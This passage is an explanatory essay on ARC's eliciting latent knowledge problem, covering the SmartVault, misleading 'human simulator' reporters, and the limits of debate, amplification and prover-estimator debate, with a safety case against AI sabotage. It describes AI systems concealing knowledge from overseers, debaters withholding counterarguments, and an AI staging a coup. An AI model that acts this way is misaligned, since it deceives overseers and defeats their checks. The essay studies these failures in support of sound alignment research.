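# Eliciting latent knowledge as a common bottleneck of AI alignment plans

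## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and what ARC claimed about it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to do its task but does not state in its outputs. For example, a model that predicts video may have to compute each object's position and speed to generate the next frame, but it outputs only the frame. The problem arises in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, because developers mostly train and check models by judging their outputs. A model can therefore have information that would change the developers' judgement but that they never see.

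Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they published through the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano founded ARC, a non-profit, in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. Ajeya Cotra, who collaborated on the writing, worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano as an inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the now standard method of training models on people's ratings, and as a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano announced his 2026 return to ARC as executive director in *Returning to ARC*. ARC still refers readers to the 2021 report for an account of its broader agenda.

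ARC did not present the problem as new. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organization, had long been interested in ontology identification, the task of matching an AI's model of the world with a human's. Christiano and colleagues ask readers who think ELK is important to give MIRI significant credit for it. They regard John Wentworth's "pointers problem", the question of which things in the world correspond to the variables inside an agent's model, as essentially the same problem. In *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, ARC described its own contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important.

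### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system made up of a building with a diamond inside and a vast number of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators to stop a sophisticated thief, so the owner builds an AI to do it.

The core of that AI is a model that Christiano and colleagues call the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the developers train another model to imitate those judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted score. This design is attractive because nobody needs to understand the actions, and the best ones may be far too complicated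 for a person to follow.

Some action sequences end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with the real diamond gone and the camera still showing one. On video, these outcomes look the same as success. Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for lay readers, gives a cruder example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The raters see a diamond and approve, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape up photographs. This can happen even if the AI fully understands the trick, because its training rewards a video that looks right.

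An obvious response is to install more cameras, perhaps watching each other. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but unsatisfying, because it may stop working against sufficiently complex plans and because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

Their alternative starts from the information the predictor already has. Suppose a robber is going to tamper with the camera feed so that it shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that video. Something in its computation must reflect the tampering, or it could not have forecast the video accurately once the video stopped showing the room. In this loose sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Anyone can understand that the camera is not showing what is in the room, even if they could never follow how the tampering worked. If people could ask the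 predictor whether the camera shows the real room and get a truthful answer, they could reject every plan that relies on tampering.

### Two reporters with the same training score

To ask the predictor questions, the developers add a reporter, which is a second output branch, or "head", on the same network. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, but it outputs answers instead of video.

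The simplest way to train the reporter is to use easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. They answer questions about those episodes, and the reporter is trained to match their answers. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

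To see how this could go wrong, ARC assumes that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities attached. "Inference" means computing the likely values of the unseen variables from the seen ones. The two nets have different variables. Two quite different reporters then fit the training data.

The **direct translator** is the one ARC wants. It converts the values the predictor has worked out into the human's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". Conversion is easy in that case because the translator can search the points for the diamond and choose the human's value that covers its location.

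The **human simulator** is the unwanted reporter. It takes only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, then runs the human's inference on them. It answers with whatever a human would believe after seeing the same things, and ignores everything else the predictor worked out.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much these differ. The question is always "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training set has 1,000 clips in which people can check what happened, and the vault later produces 10 clips in which the diamond is gone and no human could detect the tampering.

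| Clips (invented numbers) | Number | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond plainly there | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: diamond plainly stolen | 100 | No | No | No |
| Later: diamond gone, tampering undetectable | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a reporter gets one penalty point for each answer that differs from the human's. Both reporters get zero points on the 1,000 training clips, so the data gives the training process no basis for choosing between them. On the 10 later clips, the direct translator is always right and the human simulator is always wrong. The human simulator is still about 99% accurate across all 1,010 clips, which would look excellent in a test report. But its 10 failures are not random, because the vault searches for plans whose results look good to people, and that search can lead to the kind of theft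 a reporter misses.

Adding the 10 clips to the training set would make the problem worse, because people would label them "yes" and the direct translator would be marked wrong for ten correct answers. Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. If the labellers get 3 of the original 1,000 clips wrong in some predictable way, a reporter that copies their mistakes is marked wrong on none of the clips, while an honest one is marked wrong on three. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but mostly set it aside, because they see several promising ways to reduce labelling errors and the tie remains even when the labels are perfect.

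### How ARC decides that a method fails

The reasoning about the two reporters is one round of what ARC treats as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, here the one that uses easy questions. The breaker describes a test case, here the predictor and the human with different Bayes nets. The builder says what reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder can press the breaker for details and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that training would favour the good reporter. If the builder can't show either, the story is a counterexample and the builder needs a new strategy. The game ends well if somebody finds a strategy that nobody can break. ARC would also count it as a result if the game ended with a test case that defeats every strategy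 anyone can think of and makes it doubtful that ELK is possible.

A counterexample in this sense only has to be possible, not likely. Nobody at ARC believes that a real neural network is one big Bayes net, but they argue that a network could do some of its reasoning that way, since this is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. They also argue that a method that fails in such a simple case is unlikely to do better in a messier one. Under this worst-case standard, a method has to work whatever form the trained model's reasoning takes.

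Christiano had set out the reasons some months earlier in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for preventing serious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes with scale, and he wanted one that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. It is also quicker to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to establish how it behaves in practice. The 2021 report adds that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after they can, with little warning or time to find a replacement. The standard is demanding, and much of the later disagreement about ELK is about whether anyone needs to meet it.

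ARC also wants methods to be competitive, meaning that they need only a little more computation than training the same system with no safety measures, which Christiano calls the "unaligned benchmark". If the safe version is far more expensive, somebody will build the unaligned one instead. This limit matters a great deal to the argument about particular schemes, because several of them might work if computation were unlimited.

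The problem can now be stated fairly exactly, in terms of a benchmark model $M_\theta$ and a training loss $\mathcal{L}$, which training reduces until it reaches parameters $\theta^*$. A solution supplies a modified model that can also answer a question $Q$ in ordinary language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation to the benchmark. The modified model must run about as fast as $M_{\theta^*}$ and, when not asked a question, do about as well on the original loss. When asked $Q$, it must give an answer $A$ that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than another answer $A'$.

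The problem depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, and Christiano and colleagues say openly that they have no formal definition. Instead, they let the breaker use a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The typical sign of that knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. For example, if a vault's model predicts a convincing fake on the pedestal but reports that the diamond is still in the room, it fails on any reasonable understanding of knowledge. They expect to need a better definition only when somebody has a method good enough to make the counterexamples debatable.

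The same preference for clear cases explains the restriction to narrow elicitation, which means getting right answers only to plain questions that humans already understand, where the correct answer would be obvious to anyone who saw what happened. Suppose somebody replaces a chair in a room with a new one chosen to look identical. A model that then says the same chair has been there all along is unambiguously wrong, and narrow elicitation has to catch that error. It doesn't have to settle whether a chair remains the same after someone has replaced it splinter by splinter. The model also doesn't have to teach people new concepts or tell them about events they have no way to ask about.

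### The schemes ARC had in view

By 2021 alignment researchers had several proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. ARC's argument concerns four of them.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. Each side is meant to have a reason to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can reach sound verdicts on questions too hard for a person to answer alone.

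In amplification, a human with AI helpers splits a hard task into parts simple enough to check, and developers train a model on the combined result. That model can serve as a better helper in the next round, so people can supervise a growing range of tasks.

Imitative generalization searches for the added information that would let humans, with AI assistance, make the best predictions themselves, whereas ordinary training searches for a network that predicts the data. The search penalizes changes to the humans' picture of the world that they find improbable. If the method works, people gain the knowledge to label the difficult clips themselves.

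Interpretability research examines a trained network's internals to find out how it computes its outputs. In the easiest case, a researcher might find and read a single neuron that tracks whether the diamond is in the room.

### Three claims

Accounts of the 2021 report often compress it into the statement that ELK is the bottleneck for alignment. Christiano and colleagues made three claims that this runs together:

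- (a) Each scheme leaves ELK open, even if its other faults are cured.
- (b) A solution to ELK, together with those schemes, could complete outer alignment, which means constructing a reward that people would be happy to see an AI maximize.
- (c) ELK holds much of the difficulty that remains.

ARC gives the most argument for its claim that the schemes leave ELK open. Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate, amplification and imitative generalization "still don't address ELK", "even assuming that every other counterexample to those strategies could be overcome". They grant that debate and amplification yield AI assistants that do science and describe the results as honestly as they can, but worry that training may give the predictor knowledge that the assistants cannot reach with the same amount of computation. For imitative generalization, they worry that the model that predicts best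 may contain nothing a human recognizes as a diamond.

Interpretability does not really fit this pattern, and the sentence just quoted does not mention it. The report discusses it in an appendix, as an approach closely related to training a reporter. If the diamond corresponds to one neuron, either approach will probably find it. But if it corresponds to an extremely complicated function of the network's internals, a researcher can interpret the same network in many different ways and needs a way to choose between them. Christiano and colleagues write that if researchers could fully define the checks for making that choice, they would have a plausible solution to ELK. So complete success in interpretability would solve ELK, but in 2021 ARC thought researchers still lacked a rule for choosing between interpretations.

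ARC argues that the schemes are insufficient by giving, for each one, a consistent story in which the scheme runs as intended and the reporter still misleads people. This is a weaker result than a reduction in the computer science sense, which would show how any solution to one problem yields a solution to another. ARC has no such theorem linking the safety of debate, for example, to ELK. Its argument also depends on its worst-case standard, since debate could work well on every model that anyone actually trains and still leave worst-case ELK open.

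The claim about outer alignment is that solving ELK would help solve this larger problem. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, which becomes clever enough to stage a coup and force everyone to give its cakes top marks. They want that AI's skills without having to train it. Their plan uses imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let an assisted human bake equally good cakes. The most useful instructions may contain an opaque model of the world, which a solution to ELK would translate into concepts like "people" and "alive". The assisted human then scores predicted futures on simple grounds, such as whether people are safe and keep their options open, and leaves deeper questions about what is good to wiser people later. Developers use the scores to train a new AI.

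ARC expects plain answers to plain questions to be enough for the scoring, so narrow elicitation would be enough. It hedges the whole plan heavily, calling its ideas "still rough" and saying that a solution to ELK "may be sufficient" for outer alignment. Even a perfect version of the plan would not remove the danger of an AI that behaves well throughout training and seeks power once deployed. That danger belongs to inner alignment, the problem of making sure that the trained system pursues the goal its reward describes. For inner alignment, ARC hopes only that the techniques needed for ELK would carry over.

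Christiano and colleagues write that ELK "contains much of the difficulty of the entire plan", meaning the plan with the cakes, not alignment in general. Elsewhere they go further and call ELK "a good candidate" for the subproblem that contains the real substance of alignment. In a talk abstract included in Gerlach's event listing, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano writes more cautiously that getting a model to report what it knows "would go much of the way" to making powerful AI safe to deploy, even if the method worked only in the most straightforward cases.

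The argument that the schemes leave ELK open cannot support this claim about difficulty, because it assumes all the other faults away and so gives no evidence about how hard they are to fix. Making debate work could be ten times harder than ELK, and the argument would still hold. The claim rests on ARC's judgement after looking at the more obvious hard cases in each step of its plan, and on Christiano's own experience. He had spent some time on the obstacles to debate and amplification and thought the most severe were those that remain when everything else goes right. This is a respectable reason to work on ELK first, but it is much weaker evidence than a counterexample.

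Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and 25% that major progress would change ARC's whole picture of the problem within a year. Christiano, Cotra and Xu held different views, and the report gives figures only for Christiano. Elsewhere they were more optimistic about the coming year and expected significant progress by the end of 2022, though they would also have counted a clear understanding of why the problem is hard as progress. They did not know how much of ELK they had captured by studying mismatched Bayes nets. That part might be 50% of the remaining difficulty, or 5%.

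In *My research methodology*, Christiano had guessed at a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for the whole problem of serious misalignment that had no plausible story of failure. Taken at face value, and assuming that any such strategy must include a solution to ELK, the two guesses imply that solving ELK would leave between an even chance and near certainty of solving the rest. The figures are rough and do not measure quite the same thing, but they fit the view that ELK was a large part of the difficulty of alignment.

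## Why debate and amplification may leave a model's knowledge unreported

In the SmartVault example, the human simulator survives training because every label comes from someone who only watched the video. An obvious fix is to get labels from people who know more than the video shows. Christiano and colleagues try several versions of this fix, including debate and amplification, which are meant to give the labellers that extra knowledge. ARC's argument against these two methods builds on the failure of a simpler version that uses no AI help.

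### Labels from the person who did the tampering

Suppose a trusted person runs the vault by hand, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the clip. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera if they went looking. The operator happens to think of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the footage is genuine. The operator labels the clip "tampering". A reporter that copies the observer gets this clip wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so the training data now favour the direct translator, which is the reporter ARC wants.

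Unfortunately, a better-informed bad reporter also gets the clip right. It uses everything humans understand about the world to draw the best conclusions it can from the video, which is like simulating an observer patient enough to check all hundred flaws. Perfect inference is impossible, since the operator could encrypt a message that no observer could decode, but the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecast that the tampered footage would look fine, it must have inferred which flaw the operator used, and the reporter's best inference can identify that flaw too. If the predictor did not detect the tampering, the direct translator also gets the clip wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge some subtleties but conclude that no clip in the training set gives the direct translator an advantage.

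The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses something that no human knows. In ARC's example, an attack corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know, so the conditions for the attack look innocuous to them. A reporter that reasons only with human concepts will miss this attack. The operator can't deliberately add such attacks to the training set, because an operator could only produce one by accident and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching. ARC still uses "human simulator" for this stronger kind of reporter, which answers as the best-informed possible human would.

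### Helpers that extend what people understand

If the problem is that people lack some concepts, AI systems could help people learn them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and they suppose that AI helpers speed this up enormously. The helpers might be untrustworthy, and debate and amplification are meant to address this by training AI systems only on tasks that people can keep splitting until a human can judge the smallest parts directly.

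*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library doesn't behave that way. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that it describes a different version from the one in use. A human can now settle the dispute by checking a version number, without reading the rest of the code. In amplification there is no opponent, and the person and the helpers would divide up the review and combine the results.

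ARC grants that all of this works and that the helpers are honest. The operator then uses the best understanding that people and helpers have reached together, perhaps including the fact about transistors, to plan tampering. A reporter limited to the original human concepts now makes mistakes in training, so the training process can reject it.

The new counterexample is that bringing people to that understanding may take more effort than training the predictor. The predictor got its knowledge by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, while the helpers' knowledge comes from changes to the human picture of the world that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's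 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources than training a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks that predict biological systems well, though people may understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

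So the predictor may have some knowledge that honest helpers could not pass on within the budget. The bad reporter then makes its best inference using only the concepts the helpers managed to teach. As far as the people and the helpers can tell, all its answers in training are correct.

This step is only plausible, as Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote. They write that a builder might show that "anything learnable by gradient descent is learnable by groups of humans doing science", which would defeat the counterexample, but they don't see how. Whatever method of discovery the builder suggests, the breaker can reply that it wouldn't uncover this particular feature of the world, and Christiano and colleagues see no way to show that the breaker's replies contradict each other. That is enough for the breaker to win the round under ARC's rules, but the protein example is still an intuition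 about relative difficulty that the argument doesn't measure.

### What the cost gap does to the reporter

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 1,000 units of computation, and that it learns 100 ways to fool a camera that no human knows about. That is an average of 10 units for each trick. ARC wants a safe method to add only a little computation, but suppose the developers use another 1,000 units on helpers that discover these tricks and explain them to people.

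| Cost of explaining a trick, compared with learning it (invented) | Tricks explained for 1,000 extra units | Tricks the reporter can miss | Total bill, including training, for explaining all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 0 | 2,000 units |
| Ten times as much | 10 | 90 | 11,000 units |
| A hundred times as much | 1 | 99 | 101,000 units |

If explaining a trick takes ten times as much work as learning it, the operator can stage and correctly label tampering that uses 10 of the 100 tricks. The bad reporter recognizes these 10 because people now understand them. The direct translator recognizes them too, so the two again score equally. Once the vault is running, its search discards plans that use the 10 explained tricks, because the reporter flags them, but plans that use the other 90 still get high scores. A thorough search needs to find only one such plan, so explaining 10 tricks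 instead of 1 may help the owner very little.

The last column of the table shows how much the argument depends on ARC's competitive requirement. With no limit on computation, developers could use the 11,000 or even the 101,000 units, and the helpers would explain everything, leaving nothing for the bad reporter to miss. ARC's limit is much tighter than the one in the table, since the report adds that the extra computation should ideally grow more slowly than the computation the original system uses. If developers may add only 10%, or 100 units, they can't explain more than 10 of the 100 tricks, even when explaining a trick takes no more computation than learning it. However, ARC expects the predictor and the helpers to train side by side, which might let them share some of the work.

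These numbers understate what debate can do in one respect, because debaters only have to explain what matters to the plan under discussion, not teach people everything the predictor knows in advance. If explanation takes ten times the resources, 1,000 units are enough for ten explanations, which would be plenty for a vault whose best plans never use more than five unfamiliar tricks. A developer might reasonably rely on this, but ARC can't under its own standard, because nothing rules out a vault whose best plans need fifty.

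Debaters could also start as copies of the predictor, so that they have its knowledge. They would not need to learn it a second time, but the protein example suggests that learning it may be easier than explaining it. A copy of the protein network already has the right shape for the protein, but it lacks an account of the folding in steps that a person can check.

People could also give up on understanding the world in the ordinary way and adopt whatever model gradient descent finds, which is the idea behind imitative generalization. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar form of debate, in which the debaters propose whole models of the world and the judge scores them against the data. A single move in such a debate might be as large as the debater's own network.

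### Where the scenario came from

Christiano reached this scenario after working on difficulties that arise earlier, and two of those listed in the 2021 report are closely related to it. One is informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough insight into how an AI produced a piece of work to reward it correctly. An overseer can lack this insight even if it is cleverer than the AI, just as a brilliant examiner may be unable to find out where a student copied an essay from, though the student knows. The other is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with debate. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that the honest opponent can't find the mistake, even when both sides know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this arose in the experiments by itself, and they think debates may naturally end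 up this way in some settings. In both problems, somebody knows something that never reaches the judge in a usable form, and in ARC's scenario this happens even when every helper is honest.

### Simple facts with complicated evidence

This may not apply to the SmartVault. "The thief put a screen in front of the camera" is a short sentence anyone can understand. Suppose one AI argues for approving each plan, another argues against, and both know about the screen. The one arguing against has a strong reason to mention it, and the owner would reject the plan on hearing it. On this view, ordinary debate should handle ARC's own example because nothing in it is obfuscated.

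If the honest debater says there is a screen, the other AI will deny it, and the owner needs some way to tell who is right. The evidence may be complicated even though the fact is simple. In ARC's hard case, the predictor's model of the world makes good forecasts for no reason that anyone can state. To show that there is a screen, the honest debater has to convince the owner that this enormous model describes reality well, and then that the model implies a screen. The owner can't check either step directly.

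Letting the owner inspect the predictor's computation doesn't settle the matter either. The owner can look at only a tiny part of it, and would reach different verdicts depending on which part they saw. There may be no short proof that one part is the right one to look at. This is why ARC wants a model that answers truthfully about any part a person knows how to ask about, instead of inventing an answer that sounds good.

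A cautious owner could disbelieve any argument too complicated to follow, and reject a plan unless somebody can show in plain steps that the diamond will be safe. This is probably the best practical answer a supporter of debate can give, because when debate can't establish that a plan is safe, the owner rejects it instead of unknowingly accepting a dangerous one. But the owner would also reject good plans whose safety nobody can explain, and those may include the only ones that stop a sophisticated thief. The owner also has to recognize when an explanation is incomplete. "The camera works, the door is locked and the memory readings are normal" is easy to follow, and somebody who has never heard of the transistor attack may find it sufficient.

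### Doubly-efficient debate

Since 2021 the main progress on debate has been mathematical. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little computation can reach correct verdicts on problems far too large for it to solve. The proof set no limit on the debaters' computation, and the honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption. They model a task as a computation of $T$ steps, some of which consult an "oracle", a black box that stands for human judgement. One debater writes out the steps and the other can object to one of them. The judge then checks the disputed step and ignores the rest. If the computation uses an amount $S$ of memory and the human judgements never vary, the costs are as follows, up to constant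 factors:

- Each honest debater takes about $T \log T$ steps.
- The judge takes about $S \log T$ steps.
- The number of questions put to humans is fixed, however large $T$ becomes.

For a million-step argument, $T \log T$ is about 20 million, a large but not absurd amount of work for the debaters. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgements that vary at random. The honest side then wins with probability above one half, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. They also checked the main theorem for this case in the proof assistant Lean. Their motivating example is a long legal contract. With such a protocol, human raters would need to see only a fixed number of its sentences, however long it was.

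The competition between debaters matters here. Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover, but the best-known theorems about this are false for computations that consult a black box, or oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient single-prover protocols for such computations.

This result would answer ARC only if the $T$ steps exist and the debaters can feasibly write them out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a "key requirement, and limitation" that the debaters can produce reasoning in ordinary language that people could, with enough care, have judged to be correct. ARC's breaker denies that the debaters can do this. In the invented example, $T$ measures the length of the explanation. The theorem keeps the human's share of the work small as $T$ grows, but the debaters still have to produce the whole explanation. If explaining takes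 a hundred times as much work as learning, the theorem does not reduce that ratio.

*How to Avoid Debate* also starts from a computation that uses human judgement, so dropping the second debater does not by itself avoid the difficulty.

### Prover-estimator debate and obfuscated arguments

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work, and the recursive debates in the original proposal avoided it by examining one disputed part at a time. This also makes them vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an example from Barnes in which the debate is about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that widely used encryption depends on that difficulty.

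The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which one. So the honest debater guesses, and the dishonest one splits the chosen range into ten again. In a simple case with one false claim at each level, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of choosing the false claim every time for six rounds. It would take about a million training debates to get one in which the honest debater exposes the lie.

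Prover-estimator debate changes the roles so that nobody has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, states an answer and splits the argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives only the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one. In each round, Alice gains only to the extent that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent or, at the end, differ from the human's judgment, and only if she named the direction of the error correctly.

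Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, on which Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she uses the same strategy in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. In an ordinary debate, Bob would lose to this obfuscated argument because he couldn't point to the mistake, but here Alice has to point to a mistake in Bob's probabilities. She therefore can't benefit from a flaw that she can't find herself.

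The theorem gives two bounds on Alice's average payoff $V$. If she is honest and the assumptions below hold, then on nearly all questions

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

Whatever strategy she uses, some affordable strategy for Bob holds her average over all questions to

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta.$$

Here $d$ is the number of levels in the argument, $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation, and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes in its parts. If $\rho = 2$ and $d = 6$, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/128, while an Alice who is right half the time can expect at most about half of that. Training therefore pushes her towards correct answers, and detecting the difference takes roughly $2^6 = 64$ debates, whereas the older method needed a million.

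Bob's computation stays within a fixed multiple of Alice's, but that multiple includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is more than a billion, so in practice Alice would have to split her arguments into only a few parts at a time.

The first assumption is stability. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. Overturning the majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho = 4$. A mathematical proof is much less stable because one false step can ruin it, and they suggest giving such claims to a proof checker instead. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer,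 she loses. The researchers accept this because the protocol cannot tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable, and they consider it safer to reject both.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors later, found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version by basing the definition on the overall probability of each subclaim.

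The other assumption is that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subquestion. Both assumptions must hold almost always. The paper's strongest conclusion is that at equilibrium, when Alice commits to her best strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, her answers are correct with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a target error that the user chooses. To guarantee 95% accuracy with $\rho = 2$ and $d = 6$, each assumption may fail on no more than about one question in 12,800.

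### Whether the theorems answer ARC

Prover-estimator debate is a substantial answer to the obfuscated arguments problem, but it doesn't address ARC's objection, because ARC had already granted that someone would solve that problem.

The gap arises because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers only questions where a "yes" and a "no" each have a proof that people could check piece by piece, given enough time. They say their assumption about subquestions is meant to capture problems whose answers an AI "in some sense" knows. This notion of knowledge is more demanding than ARC's. The SmartVault's predictor knows about the transistor attack in ARC's loose sense, because it forecasts the resulting video correctly. But it may be unable to break that knowledge into subclaims and judge each one correctly, down to pieces that a human would judge correctly. If so, the guarantee for an honest Alice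 doesn't apply.

If Alice can't find a stable argument that she understands, her payoff falls below a known threshold, so developers can see that training hasn't worked. In principle, a visible failure is much better than a reporter that scores perfectly while missing thefts. But the payoff depends on how people judge the smallest subclaims. If they look at the memory readings and wrongly call them normal, Alice can get a good payoff for telling them that the diamond is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they would like future protocols to address.

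The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training, and the vault's search can find the rare questions on which the method fails. Information beyond the verdict also matters in a debate, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can reach correct verdicts and still have considerable freedom over what else they convey to the judge.

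Experiments so far have not tested ARC's scenario, in which the debater's advantage is knowledge that it can't put in a form the judge can check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies up to 2024 and reports that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text the judges hadn't read. The benefit did not carry over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information. A debater who has read a text can quote from it, so success with hidden texts is little evidence that debate would work in ARC's scenario.

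### A safety case that limits the damage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Developers train the AI through debate, with prover-estimator debate as the intended protocol, and keep training it while it works. They would have to defend four claims:

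1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The claim that training has succeeded could be wrong because a model might deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward. For example, a debater might never try a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. This is close to withholding latent knowledge. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and they expect it will take new methods that look inside the model. One candidate they list is heuristic explanations, the kind of structured but unproven account of a model's behaviour that ARC later studied.

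Most of the gap that ARC describes falls under another of Buhl and colleagues' assumptions, "good human input", meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions people have to judge. In ARC's scenario this is false for some questions, and nobody can tell which ones. Buhl and colleagues make the assumption more believable by narrowing the setting. The questions concern AI research, exclude value judgements, and would each take a human about 5 to 15 days. One copy of the AI gives advice but can't run code. Another works in a sealed data centre for a limited period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The AI is only slightly better than humans, and Buhl and colleagues explicitly assume that it isn't extremely superhuman.

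These limits make ARC's scenario less likely and less harmful. An AI that is only a little ahead of its supervisors probably has less knowledge that would take a great deal of effort to explain. The most harm one bad decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, also has to be small compared with what is at stake. This is a good defence against random errors, but a weaker one against an error that people make every time, because continued training uses the same human judgements and would keep rewarding the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety along these lines, though they hope better techniques will change that.

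The work on debate since 2021 has not refuted ARC's counterexample. The theorems assume that human-checkable reasoning can be produced with an acceptable amount of effort, and the safety case covers a setting where this is more likely to be true. Neither shows that groups of people with AI helpers can learn whatever gradient descent can, which is what Christiano and colleagues said a builder would have to argue. But Christiano and colleagues have not shown the opposite, and a developer who doesn't hold to the worst-case standard could accept their counterexample and still expect debate to work on the next several generations of models. They knew of people in 2021 with roughly this view, who hoped to use debate on weaker systems and have those systems help solve alignment before stronger ones arrived. Whether that is reasonable depends on how quickly the effort needed to explain what models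 know grows as they become more capable, and none of this work measures that.

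## Imitative generalization and models that humans cannot read

ARC objects to debate and amplification because explaining what a network has learned may take far more work than learning it did. Imitative generalization is meant to avoid the need for an explanation by searching for the information most useful for prediction and having people take it as given. Christiano proposed it in 2020 and developed it with Beth Barnes at OpenAI.

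### Choosing what people should believe

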